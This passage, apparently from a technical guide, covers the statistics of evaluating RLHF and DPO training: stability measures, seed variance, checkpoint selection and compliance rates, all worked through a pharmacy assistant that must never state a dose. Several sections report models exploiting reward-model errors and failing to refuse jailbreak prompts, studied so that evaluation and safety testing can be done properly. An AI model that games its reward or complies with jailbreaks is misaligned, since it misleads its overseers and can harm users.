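RLHF systems that use two programs have the same mismatch, because it arises before the answer is scored. How much harm it does there is less clear, because RLHF normally includes a KL penalty that may limit the damage, and both Zhang, Li and colleagues and Dong and colleagues trained without one. Shorter answers should also help. Zhang, Li and colleagues derive an upper limit on the resulting gradient error that grows with the square of answer length, so the limit for a 300-token answer is a hundredth of that for a 3,000-token one. DPO avoids the problem during training because it doesn't generate answers.

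### Turning "stable" into numbers

Chan, Fishman and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, propose three measures of stability over time. They tested the measures on Atari games and simulated robots, but calculating them requires only a performance score at regular intervals.

Suppose the pharmacy measures the win rate at six evenly spaced checkpoints and gets 50%, 56%, 61%, 63%, 58% and 62%. The first is 50% because training starts from the current assistant.

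The first measure is the spread of the changes between neighbouring checkpoints, which here are +6, +5, +2, −5 and +4. Using changes keeps steady improvement from counting as instability. Chan and colleagues measure this spread as the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, within a sliding window. If the window covers all five changes, the 25th percentile is +2 and the 75th is +5, so the interquartile range is 3 points.

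The second is the average of the worst short-term changes, such as the worst 5%. With only five changes, the worst 20% is one change, the drop of 5 points.

The third looks at falls from the peak:

fall from peak = best win rate so far − current win rate

The falls are 0, 0, 0, 0, 5 and 1, so the largest is 5 points. Chan and colleagues average the worst share of these falls too, and here the worst third (5 and 1) averages 3 points. This measure catches slow declines that the second measure misses. A run that loses one point at each of ten checkpoints never has a large drop from one checkpoint to the next, but it ends 10 points below its peak.

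The largest measured fall depends on how often the pharmacy tests checkpoints. If it had tested only the first, third and fifth, it would have measured 50%, 61% and 58%, a fall of 3 points. Chan and colleagues therefore say that falls from the peak can be compared only between runs with the same testing interval. They also ask researchers to report the window size and the length of the run.

Some of the 5-point fall may be noise. It is the largest of several falls, and it barely exceeds the margin of error, which is about 4.5 points for the difference between two win rates from separate sets of 800 prompts. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint should reduce this noise.

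Good performance doesn't guarantee stability. Chan and colleagues found that two algorithms had similar median performance on the simulated robots, but one was more reliable on every measure taken during training.

### A stability table from preference training

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, report a different set of measures. Their method divides the reward for an answer among its sentences and then among the tokens in each sentence. They trained Gemma 2 9B with this method and with standard RLHF, using three seeds, and averaged four quantities over an early and a late period:

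| Measure | RLHF, steps 0–1,000 | S2T-RLHF, steps 0–1,000 | RLHF, steps 5,000–6,000 | S2T-RLHF, steps 5,000–6,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL from the starting model | 0.00405 | 0.00418 | 0.00523 | 0.00837 |
| Step-to-step change in the training objective | 0.01134 | 0.00101 | 0.01106 | 0.00719 |
| Variance of reward scores within a batch | 0.107 | 0.248 | 0.241 | 0.455 |
| Variance of entropy over time | 3.12 | 2.85 | 2.95 | 2.85 |

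The table labels lower values as better for every measure, and the new method has higher KL divergence and reward variance in both periods. The main evidence in its favor is the training objective, which Chen and colleagues say fluctuates less by an order of magnitude. That's true in the early period, but in the late period the reduction is only 35%.

The uncertainty is also hard to interpret. The early figure for the new method's objective is 0.00101 ± 0.01299. This is an average absolute change, so it can't be negative for any seed, and the standard deviation of three non-negative numbers can't be more than 1.73 times their mean. Here the ratio is almost 13, so the ± can't be the standard deviation across three seeds. It may be the spread between individual steps, in which case the table doesn't show whether the advantage would appear again in another run.

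Even with clear error bars, these four measures would show only that the optimisation was stable, not whether answers got worse at any point. A run with a learning rate of zero, for example, would have no KL divergence, but the model would learn nothing.

Chen and colleagues compared the finished models, using GPT-4o mini as judge. The new method won 53% of comparisons with standard RLHF and tied 10.5%, a win rate of about 58% if ties count as half. That suggests a better final model, but it isn't evidence of stability. Their stress tests are more relevant, because they show how far the models drifted from the starting model at higher learning rates. A version that divided the reward only among tokens drifted fastest, while the full method drifted less. This evidence comes from smoothed curves of the first 500 steps, and win rates at regular checkpoints would have made it much stronger.

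### Why a smooth curve proves little

Training can appear stable while a model exploits a reward model's errors. In the over-optimization experiments by Gao and colleagues, the proxy's score kept climbing after true quality had begun to fall. In *Deep Research as Rubric*, a more recent example, the average training reward rose from 0.24 to 0.66 over four rounds, but scores on outside tests collapsed after the second. Meanwhile, the gradient norm and the KL divergence from the previous round's model both declined, which made training appear more stable.

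DPO has a similar problem, because its loss can improve while the win rate falls. Zhang and Ranganath give two reasons.

One reason the loss can improve while the win rate falls is that the loss covers only stored answers. Suppose the starting model answers a question about insulin with a clear answer 40% of the time, a vague one 40% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The stored pair contains only the clear and vague answers. After training, the model gives the clear answer 20% of the time, the vague one 5% and the wrong one 75%. The clear answer is now half as likely and the vague one an eighth as likely, so with β = 0.1 the loss improves from 0.693 to 0.626. If people always prefer clear to vague and vague to wrong, the win rate against the starting model falls from 50% to about 26%.

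Fresh answers from the model would expose this, but the other reason would remain. The loss rewards a model for matching how often people prefer an answer. Suppose only two answers are possible, the starting model gives each half the time, and people prefer the first 60% of the time. With β = 1, the loss on this pair is lowest, at 0.673, when the model gives the first answer 60% of the time. Its win rate against the starting model is then 51%. A model that gives the first answer 90% of the time has a higher win rate, 54%, but a worse loss, 0.984.

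Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, likewise warn against using the loss on held-out pairs to decide when to stop training, because it only loosely tracks the quality of the model's writing. The loss is more useful in RLHF, where a better training loss tended to go with a higher win rate across the RLHF-style runs that Zhang and Ranganath tried.

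### Choosing a checkpoint

Zhang and Ranganath advise choosing DPO checkpoints by something other than the loss, such as the win rate. *Don't stop me now* (2026) supports this with experiments on classification rather than preference training. Scoring saved checkpoints on held-back data with the metric that ultimately mattered was usually the best way to choose among them, while the training loss was generally the better guide for deciding when to stop training. The pharmacy can separate these decisions by training for a fixed number of steps and then choosing a checkpoint.

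The questions used to choose a checkpoint can't also be used to measure the published win rate, just as when choosing among variants. The pharmacy could set aside 400 questions for choosing and 800 for the final test, keeping each customer's questions in the same set. Judging six checkpoints on 400 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, takes 4,800 verdicts.

Suppose the choosing set gives the six win rates from the earlier example. The fourth checkpoint has 63% and the sixth has 62%, a difference far too small to show which is better. The pharmacy should first reject any checkpoint that fails its other checks, such as factual accuracy. If both pass, the fourth is a sensible choice because it has had less training in which to exploit errors in the preference data.

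The chosen checkpoint has a win rate of 60% on the 800 unused questions, and the pharmacy reports that figure instead of the 63%. If the pharmacy then tries the sixth checkpoint on the same 800 questions, those questions become part of the set used to choose a checkpoint, and the pharmacy needs new ones for the final test.

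## Stability across repeated training runs

The pharmacy's chosen checkpoint won 60% of its comparisons on unused questions, but it came from a single training run. Since the pharmacy plans to retrain every few months, it wants to know how much the win rate would change if it ran the same training again.

### Where the variation comes from

The random seed is the most familiar source of variation between runs. In DPO, it mainly sets the order of the training pairs. Many developers train only a small set of added weights, called LoRA adapters, in which case the seed also sets the random starting values of those weights.

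Runs with the same seed can still differ because processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order. The resulting rounding differences can grow over thousands of updates.

A third source of variation is the settings, such as β or the learning rate. The developer chooses these deliberately, but a method that works at only one learning rate is less dependable than one that works at several.

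A chat model usually picks each token at random, in proportion to its probability, so one saved model can score differently on the same prompts. The temperature setting controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model always takes the most probable token, which removes most of this variation.

The pharmacy can measure the sources one at a time:

| Source | What to repeat | What to hold fixed |
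|---|---|---|
| Sampling at test time | The test | The saved model and the prompts |
| Hardware | The training run | Seed, settings and prompts |
| Seed | The training run, with new seeds | Settings and prompts |
| Settings | Several seeds at each setting | Data and prompts |

The spread between seeds also includes variation from hardware and sampling. Suppose the standard deviation of the win rate is 1 point when the pharmacy retests one model, 3 points when it retrains with one seed, and 5 points when it changes the seed. (These numbers are invented.) Variances of independent sources add up, so the pharmacy can subtract the squares:

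seed alone = √(5² − 3²) = 4 points

hardware alone = √(3² − 1²) = 2.8 points

With only a few runs of each kind these estimates are rough, and the subtraction can even give a negative variance.

### Five runs of one method

Suppose the pharmacy trains its successor model five times, changing only the seed, and tests each version on the same 800 questions. The invented win rates are 58%, 60%, 61%, 62% and 49%. The mean is 58% and the median is 60%. The squared differences from the mean are 0, 4, 9, 16 and 81, which add up to 110, so the standard deviation is √(110/4), or 5.2 points. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 2.3 points.

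The usual multiplier of 1.96 is too small here, because five runs give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. Student's t-distribution corrects for this with a multiplier of 2.78 for five runs, 4.30 for three and 12.7 for two. The 95% interval for the method's average win rate is therefore 58% ± 6.5 points, or about 51% to 65%.

That is twice as wide as the interval over prompts for a single run, which was 57% to 63%. Adding prompts would barely reduce the uncertainty. If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, a single run tested on 800 prompts estimates the method's average with a standard error of √(5² + 1.6²), or 5.3 points. Using four times as many prompts would only reduce it to 5.1.

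Most of the spread comes from the run that scored 49%. Without it, the standard deviation would be 1.7 points. The pharmacy should check that run's log for a collapse, but it shouldn't drop the run unless the low score had a cause unrelated to the method, such as a corrupted data file. With only five runs, it can publish every score.

Besides the within-run stability measures described earlier, Chan and colleagues propose two measures of stability across runs. They argue that the standard deviation is poorly suited to training results because the results often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level.

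They measure spread by the interquartile range across runs. The five win rates, in order, are 49, 58, 60, 61 and 62, so the 25th percentile is 58, the 75th is 61 and the interquartile range is 3 points. They smooth each run's curve before computing it, so that a brief dip at the tested checkpoint doesn't look like a difference between runs. The pharmacy could get a similar effect by averaging each run's last three checkpoints.

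The interquartile range ignores the bad run entirely, which is why they pair it with a measure of risk:

worst-case performance = average final score of the worst share of runs

The average over the worst 20% of runs is 49%, and over the worst 40% it is (49 + 58)/2, or 53.5%. A pharmacy that will deploy whatever the next run produces should care more about this worst-case average than about the mean of all runs. The worst-case average is also harder to estimate, since the worst 20% here is a single run.

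Neither measure is a confidence interval. As the pharmacy adds runs, the confidence interval for the average narrows, while the measured spread between runs approaches its true value. If a paper reports "58 ± 2.3", the 2.3 may be the standard error, which makes the method look more than twice as repeatable as reporting the standard deviation, "58 ± 5.2", so readers need to know which one follows the ±.

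### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose the pharmacy wants to compare two training methods, with n runs of each. If the standard deviation between runs is σ for both, the difference between their averages has a standard error of σ × √(2/n). As with prompts, an 80% chance of detecting a true difference δ requires δ to be 1.96 + 0.84 standard errors. Solving for n gives:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

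If σ is 5 points, detecting a 2-point gain takes about 98 runs of each method, and a 5-point gain takes about 16. If σ is only 1 point, the formula gives 4 runs for a 2-point gain, though using the t-distribution raises this to 5 or 6. Comparing a method with a fixed model, such as the pharmacy's current assistant, takes about half as many runs of the method because the fixed model doesn't vary between runs.

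Nobody knows σ in advance. The pharmacy's five runs give an estimate of 5.2 points, but the 95% interval for the true value is about 3 to 15. Detecting a 5-point gain could therefore take anywhere from 7 to about 140 runs of each method.

Very small experiments can't reach significance on some tests. Chan and colleagues compare methods with a permutation test, which reassigns the runs to the two methods in every possible way and counts how often the difference is at least as large as the real one. With three runs of each method, there are only 20 ways to split them. The real split and the same split with the methods swapped always count, so the p-value can't fall below 2/20, or 10%. With five runs of each method, there are 252 splits, and the p-value can fall below 1%.

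### How much training varies in practice

The clearest measurements for DPO come from Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*. Their main subject is how to choose which pairs of answers to label, but they also tested how repeatable their training was. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with DPO on a public preference dataset, using five different seeds. Then they trained it five more times with the same seed. The standard deviations, in percentage points, were:

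| Benchmark | Five seeds | Five runs with one seed |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| TruthfulQA (avoiding common falsehoods) | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (win rate) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Average of the four | 0.3 | 0.4 |

Changing the seed added no detectable variation beyond what occurred with a fixed seed. Melikidze and colleagues attribute the fixed-seed variation to hardware and software, but on AlpacaEval 2 some of it may come from the test instead. Lambert reports that scores varied by 1.24 points when the same Olmo 3 models were tested repeatedly, without retraining, on a later version of that benchmark.

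Weak training alone doesn't explain the small spread. DPO on this dataset raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only about 3 points. With pairs chosen by the new methods, the score rose by 23 to 25 points, yet the standard deviation across five seeds was still only 0.7 to 1.2 points. This is good evidence that DPO can be much more repeatable than in the pharmacy's invented example.

Melikidze and colleagues treat a difference of 0.8 points in the average score, twice the 0.4-point standard deviation, as significant. But the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation √2 times as large, so a 95% threshold would be about 1.1 points. The threshold should be higher still for comparing ways of choosing pairs, because that step has its own randomness. When they repeated it with five seeds, the average score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points.

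In that repeat, the paper's two new methods raised the average score by 11.4 and 10.1 points. The gains in its main results are 12.7 and 12.0 points, about two and three standard deviations higher, respectively. Different settings or a lucky run could explain the difference.

Results can vary much more between runs in other kinds of fine-tuning. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) taught a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek, using supervised fine-tuning rather than preferences. They built several training datasets and interpreted the differences in accuracy between them before retraining one configuration with three seeds. The three runs scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4, a standard deviation of 4.4 points. The gap between the best and worst seeds was larger than any effect they had measured from changing the data or the training recipe.

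They calculated that confirming their largest effect, 6.3 points, would take about 11 runs of each version, and that confirming a 3.2-point effect would take about 40. They used a 90% chance of detection, which replaces 0.84 in the formula with 1.28. Both run counts are very uncertain because, by their calculation, three runs only place the true standard deviation between 2.3 and 27.7 points.

In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained models to decide when to join a group conversation, using two rewards. The models scored 0.520 and 0.549 on a measure that balances performance on speaking and staying silent. Repeated runs with one reward varied by at least the gap between these scores, so Mendi and Bent called the two results indistinguishable. They warn that researchers who compare rewards with one run each can mistake an effect of the random seed for an effect of the reward.

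### When different seeds gave identical runs

In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) ran a much larger comparison that covered 20 versions of DPO, including the original. Li trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each version and measured accuracy on school mathematics rather than win rate. No version significantly beat the original, and one, SimPO, was significantly worse. Li concluded that changing the loss function brings negligible gains.

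The experiment was too small to show that. The original DPO averaged 49.8%, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points. With that much variation and five runs of each version, a gain must be about 4 points to have an 80% chance of being detected. To limit false alarms, Li also divided the significance threshold by 19, the number of comparisons with the original. This raises the detectable gain to about 5.5 points. The best version, ORPO, led by 4.1 points and missed the stricter threshold. Li states that five runs are enough to detect a 1-point gain, but by the formula that would take about 81 runs of each version.

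A more basic problem is that runs with different seeds saw the training examples in the same order. The software that divides the data among processors has its own seed, which is 0 by default, and Li's program never passed it the run's seed. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds. Li found the fault after the main experiments, reported it and retrained some of the models.

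The fault affects the results to different degrees:

- The reinforcement learning runs did vary between seeds. The best of these methods scored 57.5%, 57.9% and 58.6%.
- For DPO and similar methods, most of the results at 0.5 and 7 billion parameters are still from before the repair. Their reported spread of zero comes from repeating one run. At 7 billion parameters, SimPO's lead over DPO, 85.8% to 83.9%, therefore rests on one distinct run of each. When Li retrained SimPO at 1.5 billion parameters with three working seeds, its score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%, so a 2-point lead from single runs means little.
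- In the comparison of 20 versions, 12 had exactly the same final loss in all five runs, which suggests that the fault affected them too. Yet the results list a spread in accuracy for every version, even though the test involved no random sampling. These two facts are hard to reconcile, and the significance tests depend on that spread.

The repaired runs at 1.5 billion parameters are more informative. The original DPO's standard deviation across three seeds was about 0.75 points, a third of its spread in the larger comparison. IPO, one of the other versions, scored at least 52.0% with every seed, while DPO never scored above 49.6%. Three runs of each are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that at least one version improves on the original at this task.

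Li also reports that DPO became less stable at 3 billion parameters, with a standard deviation of 2.01 points across two runs that scored 16.45% and 12.43%. Li calculated this by dividing by the number of runs. The usual formula divides by one less than that and gives 2.84 points. With only two runs, the 95% interval for the true standard deviation is about 1.3 to 91 points, so there is no real evidence that stability depends on size. The scores were low mainly because of formatting. The untrained model scored 10.7% when the test required an exact answer format and 62.9% when it didn't, so the gap between the two runs may be due more to formatting than to mathematical ability.

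The pharmacy can check for this fault in a few minutes by comparing the first few training batches, or the losses, from runs with two different seeds. If they match exactly, the seed isn't working.

### Settings and seeds together

Win rates can vary far more when the settings change too. Zhang and Ranganath trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with several forms of reinforcement learning, including standard RLHF. They varied the strength of the KL penalty, the function h applied to the preference probabilities, and the source of the preference judgments. Win rates against the starting model ranged from 33.8% to 70.5% on one dataset and from 44.3% to 66.7% on another. A developer who tried only one combination could have concluded that training made the model much better or much worse.

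Zhang and Ranganath don't describe repeated runs for each combination of settings, so the table can't show how much of this range comes from the settings. Some of it looks like chance. In one row, the win rate is 69% at the weakest KL penalty, 42% and 49% at the next two, and 69% again at the strongest. A gradual change in the penalty alone would be unlikely to cause this pattern. The choice of prompts doesn't explain the 27-point drop either, because the margin of error with 100 prompts is at most about 10 points.

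Zhang and Ranganath suggest training with multiple seeds to improve the chance of a successful run. Finding out whether a setting matters would take several seeds at each value. Testing four values with five seeds each takes 20 runs, which many teams can't afford for a large model. A cheaper approach is to try each value once, then repeat the best two or three with new seeds and leave the original runs out of the final average, because the values were chosen partly for those runs' scores.

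### Compliance varies too

A method can have a steady win rate while its compliance rate changes from run to run. The Greek experiment included a simple constraint, to end each answer with a line in a requested format. The models trained with the three seeds broke it in 10%, 41% and 3% of answers. Other behaviour was much steadier. All three models reasoned in Greek almost all the time, and the typical length of their reasoning varied only between 132 and 152 words. Kirouane and Petrocheilos would have missed the formatting problem if they had tested only the third seed.

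Safety training can be affected in the same way. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small models on ordinary instruction data with safety-related questions removed. They trained each model on each of two datasets with five seeds, then tested the resulting models on 440 unsafe requests. Their harmfulness score is the share of these requests that a model fulfils, so it measures how often the model breaks the rule that it should refuse. Fine-tuning raised the score in every case.

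In the most extreme case, models trained on the same data for the same time had scores as far apart as 0.73 and 0.82. Fraser and colleagues attribute the gap to the seed, but they give these figures while discussing tests at a temperature of 0.7, where random sampling also contributes. With 440 requests, sampling adds a standard deviation of at most about 0.02 to each score, so the scores of five identical models would typically span less than 0.05. The seed probably explains much of the rest, although this was the widest gap among many combinations of model, dataset and training time. Scores still differed at a temperature of zero, where Fraser and colleagues attribute any variation to the seed alone.

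They also tested individual models five times each at a temperature of 0.7. Scores generally varied more for the fine-tuned models than for the originals. A developer who tests once before fine-tuning and once after may therefore misjudge how much safety has changed, even apart from any effect of the seed.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, the largest study of this question, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) separate the randomness of preference training from that of pretraining, the earlier training on web text. They started with 75 models, pretrained on 25 datasets with three seeds for each dataset. They put each model through the same safety training (SFT followed by DPO) twice, with a different seed each time, which produced 150 models of 1 billion parameters. They then collected 20 answers from every model to each of 3,212 prompts written to get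 around a model's refusals, and computed how often each model failed to refuse each prompt.

They then measured how similar the models' refusal patterns were, using a correlation corrected for the noise of having only 20 answers. A value of 1 means that two models' failure rates rise and fall together perfectly across prompts. The averages were:

| What the two models share | Correlation |
|---|---|
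| The same pretrained model, with different post-training seeds | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, with different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither the pretraining data nor the pretraining run | 0.779 |

Which prompts a model fails on depends mostly on the particular pretraining run, and very little on the seed used for safety training. Hardware had a large effect on pretraining. When Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run with its original seed, the correlation between the resulting models was only 0.844, not much higher than with a different seed.

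Two models whose failure rates across prompts have a correlation of 0.984 can still differ in how often they fail overall. Suppose one model fails on three prompts 10%, 20% and 60% of the time, and another fails on them 15%, 25% and 65% of the time. The correlation is exactly 1, but the second model's overall failure rate is 5 percentage points higher. In the study, the post-training seed accounted for 19% of the variance in the overall failure rate, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 49% for the pretraining data.

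Variation between training runs matters when someone compares training data by testing one model from each dataset. Using a single model to estimate a dataset's average failure rate gave a standard error of 3.44 points, about as large as the typical difference between datasets. Comparing one model from each of two datasets ranked the datasets in the opposite order from the full set of models 23.4% of the time. Using three pretraining runs reduced the standard error to 1.99 points.

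These models were small, and the automatic judge often missed refusals. The average failure rate was 53% according to the judge, but 28% after a correction based on human labels. But when two of the researchers labelled answers from four of the models by hand, models from the same pretraining run still resembled each other more than models from different runs did.

The results suggest that the questions that made one successor state a dose will remain useful if the pharmacy retrains from the same starting model. If the supplier replaces that model, the old questions may miss many of the new model's failures, and the pharmacy should search for new questions. In both cases, it has to measure the compliance rate again.

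### Claims about a method and claims about a model

Whether repeated training runs are necessary depends on the claim. "The assistant we are releasing wins 60% of comparisons with the old one" describes one fixed set of weights, so the pharmacy can support it without further training runs. It does need enough prompts, and enough sampled answers if the assistant's output is random.

A single training run is weak evidence for a claim about a method, such as "Training on our staff's preferences produces a better assistant", however many prompts the test includes. Most comparisons in research papers use only one run per method. If a paper trains one model with each method and reports a 3-point lead with a narrow interval over prompts, it has shown that one model beat another, but not whether the method would win again if the training were repeated.

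The pharmacy's retraining plan depends on the method, but the pharmacy doesn't have to release every model it trains. If it requires a win rate above 55% for release, one of its five runs failed, so its best estimate is that 20% of future runs will fail, with a 95% interval from about 0.5% to 72%. It should plan for extra runs and keep the current assistant available until a new one passes.

Each new model also needs its own compliance test, even if the previous one passed, because the compliance rate can change with the seed. If a model fails, the pharmacy can train another. Once a model passes, the pharmacy should test it again on new questions, as with any model chosen for its score.

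## Measuring compliance with a constraint on a test set

The pharmacy has to define compliance before it can test a successor for it. Its rule is that the assistant must never state a dose, so every answer has to comply. Much of the research on training with constraints uses a weaker condition, which only has to hold on average across answers.

### Average cost and individual answers

Dai and colleagues started from a rule for individual answers. Their cost model scores harmful answers above zero, and they wanted every answer to every prompt to score zero or below. That is hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they trained against a condition on the average instead:

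average cost + d ≤ 0

The developer chooses d, which acts as a safety margin. Suppose d is zero, 90% of a model's answers have a cost of −2, and the other 10% have a cost of +5. The average cost is 0.9 × (−2) + 0.1 × 5 = −1.3, so the model meets the condition even though one answer in ten is harmful. Raising d to 2 would rule this model out, but training could then meet the stricter condition by lowering the cost of the harmless answers. If that cost fell to −3, the average would be −2.2, and one answer in ten would still be harmful.

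On test prompts weighted towards safety problems, crowdworkers judged 53% of the starting model's answers harmful, but only 2.45% after three rounds of training with the method. Meeting the condition didn't guarantee this reduction, so the researchers had to count harmful answers to measure it. The held-out safety test by Chittepu and colleagues has the same limitation, because it also bounds an average cost.

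A model can break the rule less often even if its average cost is higher. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) trained one model with a constraint on only its costliest answers. Its average cost was higher than that of a model trained with Safe RLHF, but 97% of its answers were judged safe, compared with 93% for the Safe RLHF model. The cost model used in training also made these judgments, so both percentages include its errors.

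The pharmacy can avoid the problem by scoring each answer 1 if it states a dose and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is then the violation rate.

### A fixed penalty for breaking the limit

Safe RLHF raises and lowers the weight on cost during training. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* fixes the weight, λ, and applies it only when the average cost is over the limit:

objective = average reward − λ × max(0, average cost − limit)

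The paper proves that the best possible model under this objective exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. For example, if R is 10 and the developer will tolerate an excess of 0.1, λ must be at least 100. The proof doesn't cover a model that falls short of the optimum after training, and the researchers chose λ by experiment rather than from this formula.

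Despite the method's name, the limit still applies to the average. The researchers acknowledge this and argue that a limit on the worst answer would make training brittle. Their cost scores run from 0 to 1, so the average also limits how many answers can score high. If the average is 0.05, at most 10% of answers can score above 0.5.

A strong penalty can make a model less helpful. With λ fixed at 30, all the test answers scored as safe, even on jailbreak prompts, but many had low reward scores because training had also suppressed harmless answers close to the safety threshold. When λ varied between 3 and 10, many answers to jailbreak prompts were unsafe. In the paper's main comparison, however, people preferred the new model to Safe RLHF on helpfulness, with a win rate of 54% over 1,172 prompts, so a fixed penalty doesn't have to make a model less helpful than Safe RLHF does.

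The paper applies the penalty to individual answers when the finished model is in use. The model writes ten answers, and the software picks the one with the highest reward after subtracting a penalty for that answer's cost. More than 90% of the chosen answers were safe, compared to 60% with Safe RLHF. This kind of filter depends on the accuracy of its cost model. In a separate check, experts judged that 56 of the 898 answers the cost model had passed, or about 6%, were unsafe.

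### Replies, prompts and conversations

A compliance rate also depends on whether the evaluator counts individual replies or whole conversations. If 99% of replies comply and the replies are independent, the chance that all 20 replies in a long conversation comply is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

Replies in one conversation usually aren't independent. An assistant that has stated a dose once may repeat it, which concentrates the violations in a few conversations. The share of conversations free of violations could be anywhere from 80%, if every violation fell in a different conversation, to 99%, if the violations were as concentrated as possible. The pharmacy can't tell from the rate per reply where in this range the true share falls, so it has to test whole conversations. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) describes earlier work that does this by drawing conversations at random from a specified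 distribution and calculating a confidence interval for the share with a catastrophic reply.

Published figures can mix rates per prompt with rates per answer. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model card for Claude 2. The developers sampled five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported harmful output in four cases. The rate per prompt is therefore 1.2%, with an interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. Users receive individual answers, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful ones. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful answers, the rate per answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%.

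The pharmacy needs the rate per reply to estimate how many doses the assistant will state each day, and the rate per conversation to estimate how many customers will see one.

### No violations in 500 tests

Suppose the successor answers 500 randomly chosen customer questions, and a pharmacist finds no doses in the answers. All 500 scores are zero, so their standard deviation is zero and the usual confidence interval has no width. Taken literally, that interval would mean the assistant never states a dose. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites advice from emergency medicine to use exact binomial intervals for such rare events.

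If the true violation rate is U, the chance of no violations in n independent tests is (1 − U)^n. The exact upper bound is the rate at which that chance is only 5%:

upper 95% bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 500 tests, the bound is 0.6%. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives almost the same answer, a shortcut called the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended it to surgeons reading reports of operations without complications, if the report covered more than 30 patients.

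An assistant that writes a million replies a day would commit 6,000 violations a day at a rate of 0.6%. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be zero. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) warns that using such a bound in later decisions out of caution may backfire. To estimate the expected number, the pharmacy has to assume how plausible each rate was before the test. If all rates were equally plausible, the expected rate after 500 clean tests is 1/502, or about 2,000 violations a day. Another standard assumption, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that.

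The same method works when the test finds violations. One violation in 500 raises the upper bound to 0.95%, and two raise it to about 1.25%.

Small tests often miss rare violations altogether. This table shows the chance that a test finds none:

| True violation rate | 500 tests | 3,000 tests | 300,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 5% | under 0.1% |
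| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 74% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97% | 5% |

To show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, the pharmacy would need about 300,000 independent tests without a violation. Kaur concludes that public benchmarks, which typically have a few hundred to about 2,000 prompts, can give good evidence about common harms but not rare ones.

Comparing two models takes even more data. An evaluator needs about 4,700 prompts per model to have an 80% chance of detecting that a new model has halved a violation rate of 1%. With its 500 questions, the pharmacy could therefore show that the successor rarely states doses, but probably not that it states them less often than the current assistant.

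The bound also assumes that the tests are independent. If the 500 questions are really 50 questions with ten wordings each, and the wording never changes the result, there are only 50 independent tests and the bound rises to 5.8%.

When a pharmacy has several firm rules and each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, the chance that at least one bound is too low can exceed 5%. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) suggests dividing the 5% among the rules. With five rules, each gets a 1% chance of error, and the bound after 500 tests without a violation becomes 0.92%.

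Skilled testers can provide stronger evidence with fewer trials. Suppose a tester can get an unsafe assistant to state a dose in 90% of sessions, but an acceptable one in only 10%. The tester is then nine times as likely to fail in a session with an acceptable assistant as in one with an unsafe assistant. Equally strong evidence from randomly chosen questions would take about 4,400 answers without a dose, if an unsafe assistant states a dose in 0.1% of answers and an acceptable one in 0.05%. The pharmacy would first have to estimate the tester's success rates, for instance by having the tester try a model that is known to state doses. Kaur also warns that a tester who sends a hundred messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial, not a hundred.

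### Asking the same question again

A model that picks its words at random may refuse a request once and fulfil it the next time. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, with five seeds at each of four temperatures. A language-model judge labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Compliance here means obeying the harmful request, which violates the constraint that the model should refuse.

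The label changed at least once on 18% to 28% of the prompts, depending on the model. Many of these changes were between refusal and a partial answer. When Larsen counted partial answers as refusals, the average across models fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

For Llama 3.1 8B, a single answer matched the majority label of all 20 answers 92.5% of the time. A single answer matched the majority of the five seeds 98.7% of the time at a temperature of 0 and 90.3% of the time at 1.0. Larsen therefore recommends more samples at higher temperatures.

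But the majority label is the wrong standard for a rule like the pharmacy's. If a question leads to a dose in 3 of 20 answers, the majority label is a refusal, yet about 15% of customers who ask it will get a dose. A test that samples one answer per question would miss this problem 85% of the time, and one that samples three would miss it 61% of the time. In Larsen's experiment, at least one of the 20 answers fully obeyed the request in 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt. For half of those, a user would need about two attempts on average to get such an answer.

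Testing each question once still gives a fair estimate of the violation rate per reply, provided that the pharmacy uses the same temperature as in deployment. For this estimate, asking 2,000 different questions once each is better than asking 100 questions 20 times each. Repeated sampling is useful for finding which questions sometimes produce violations.

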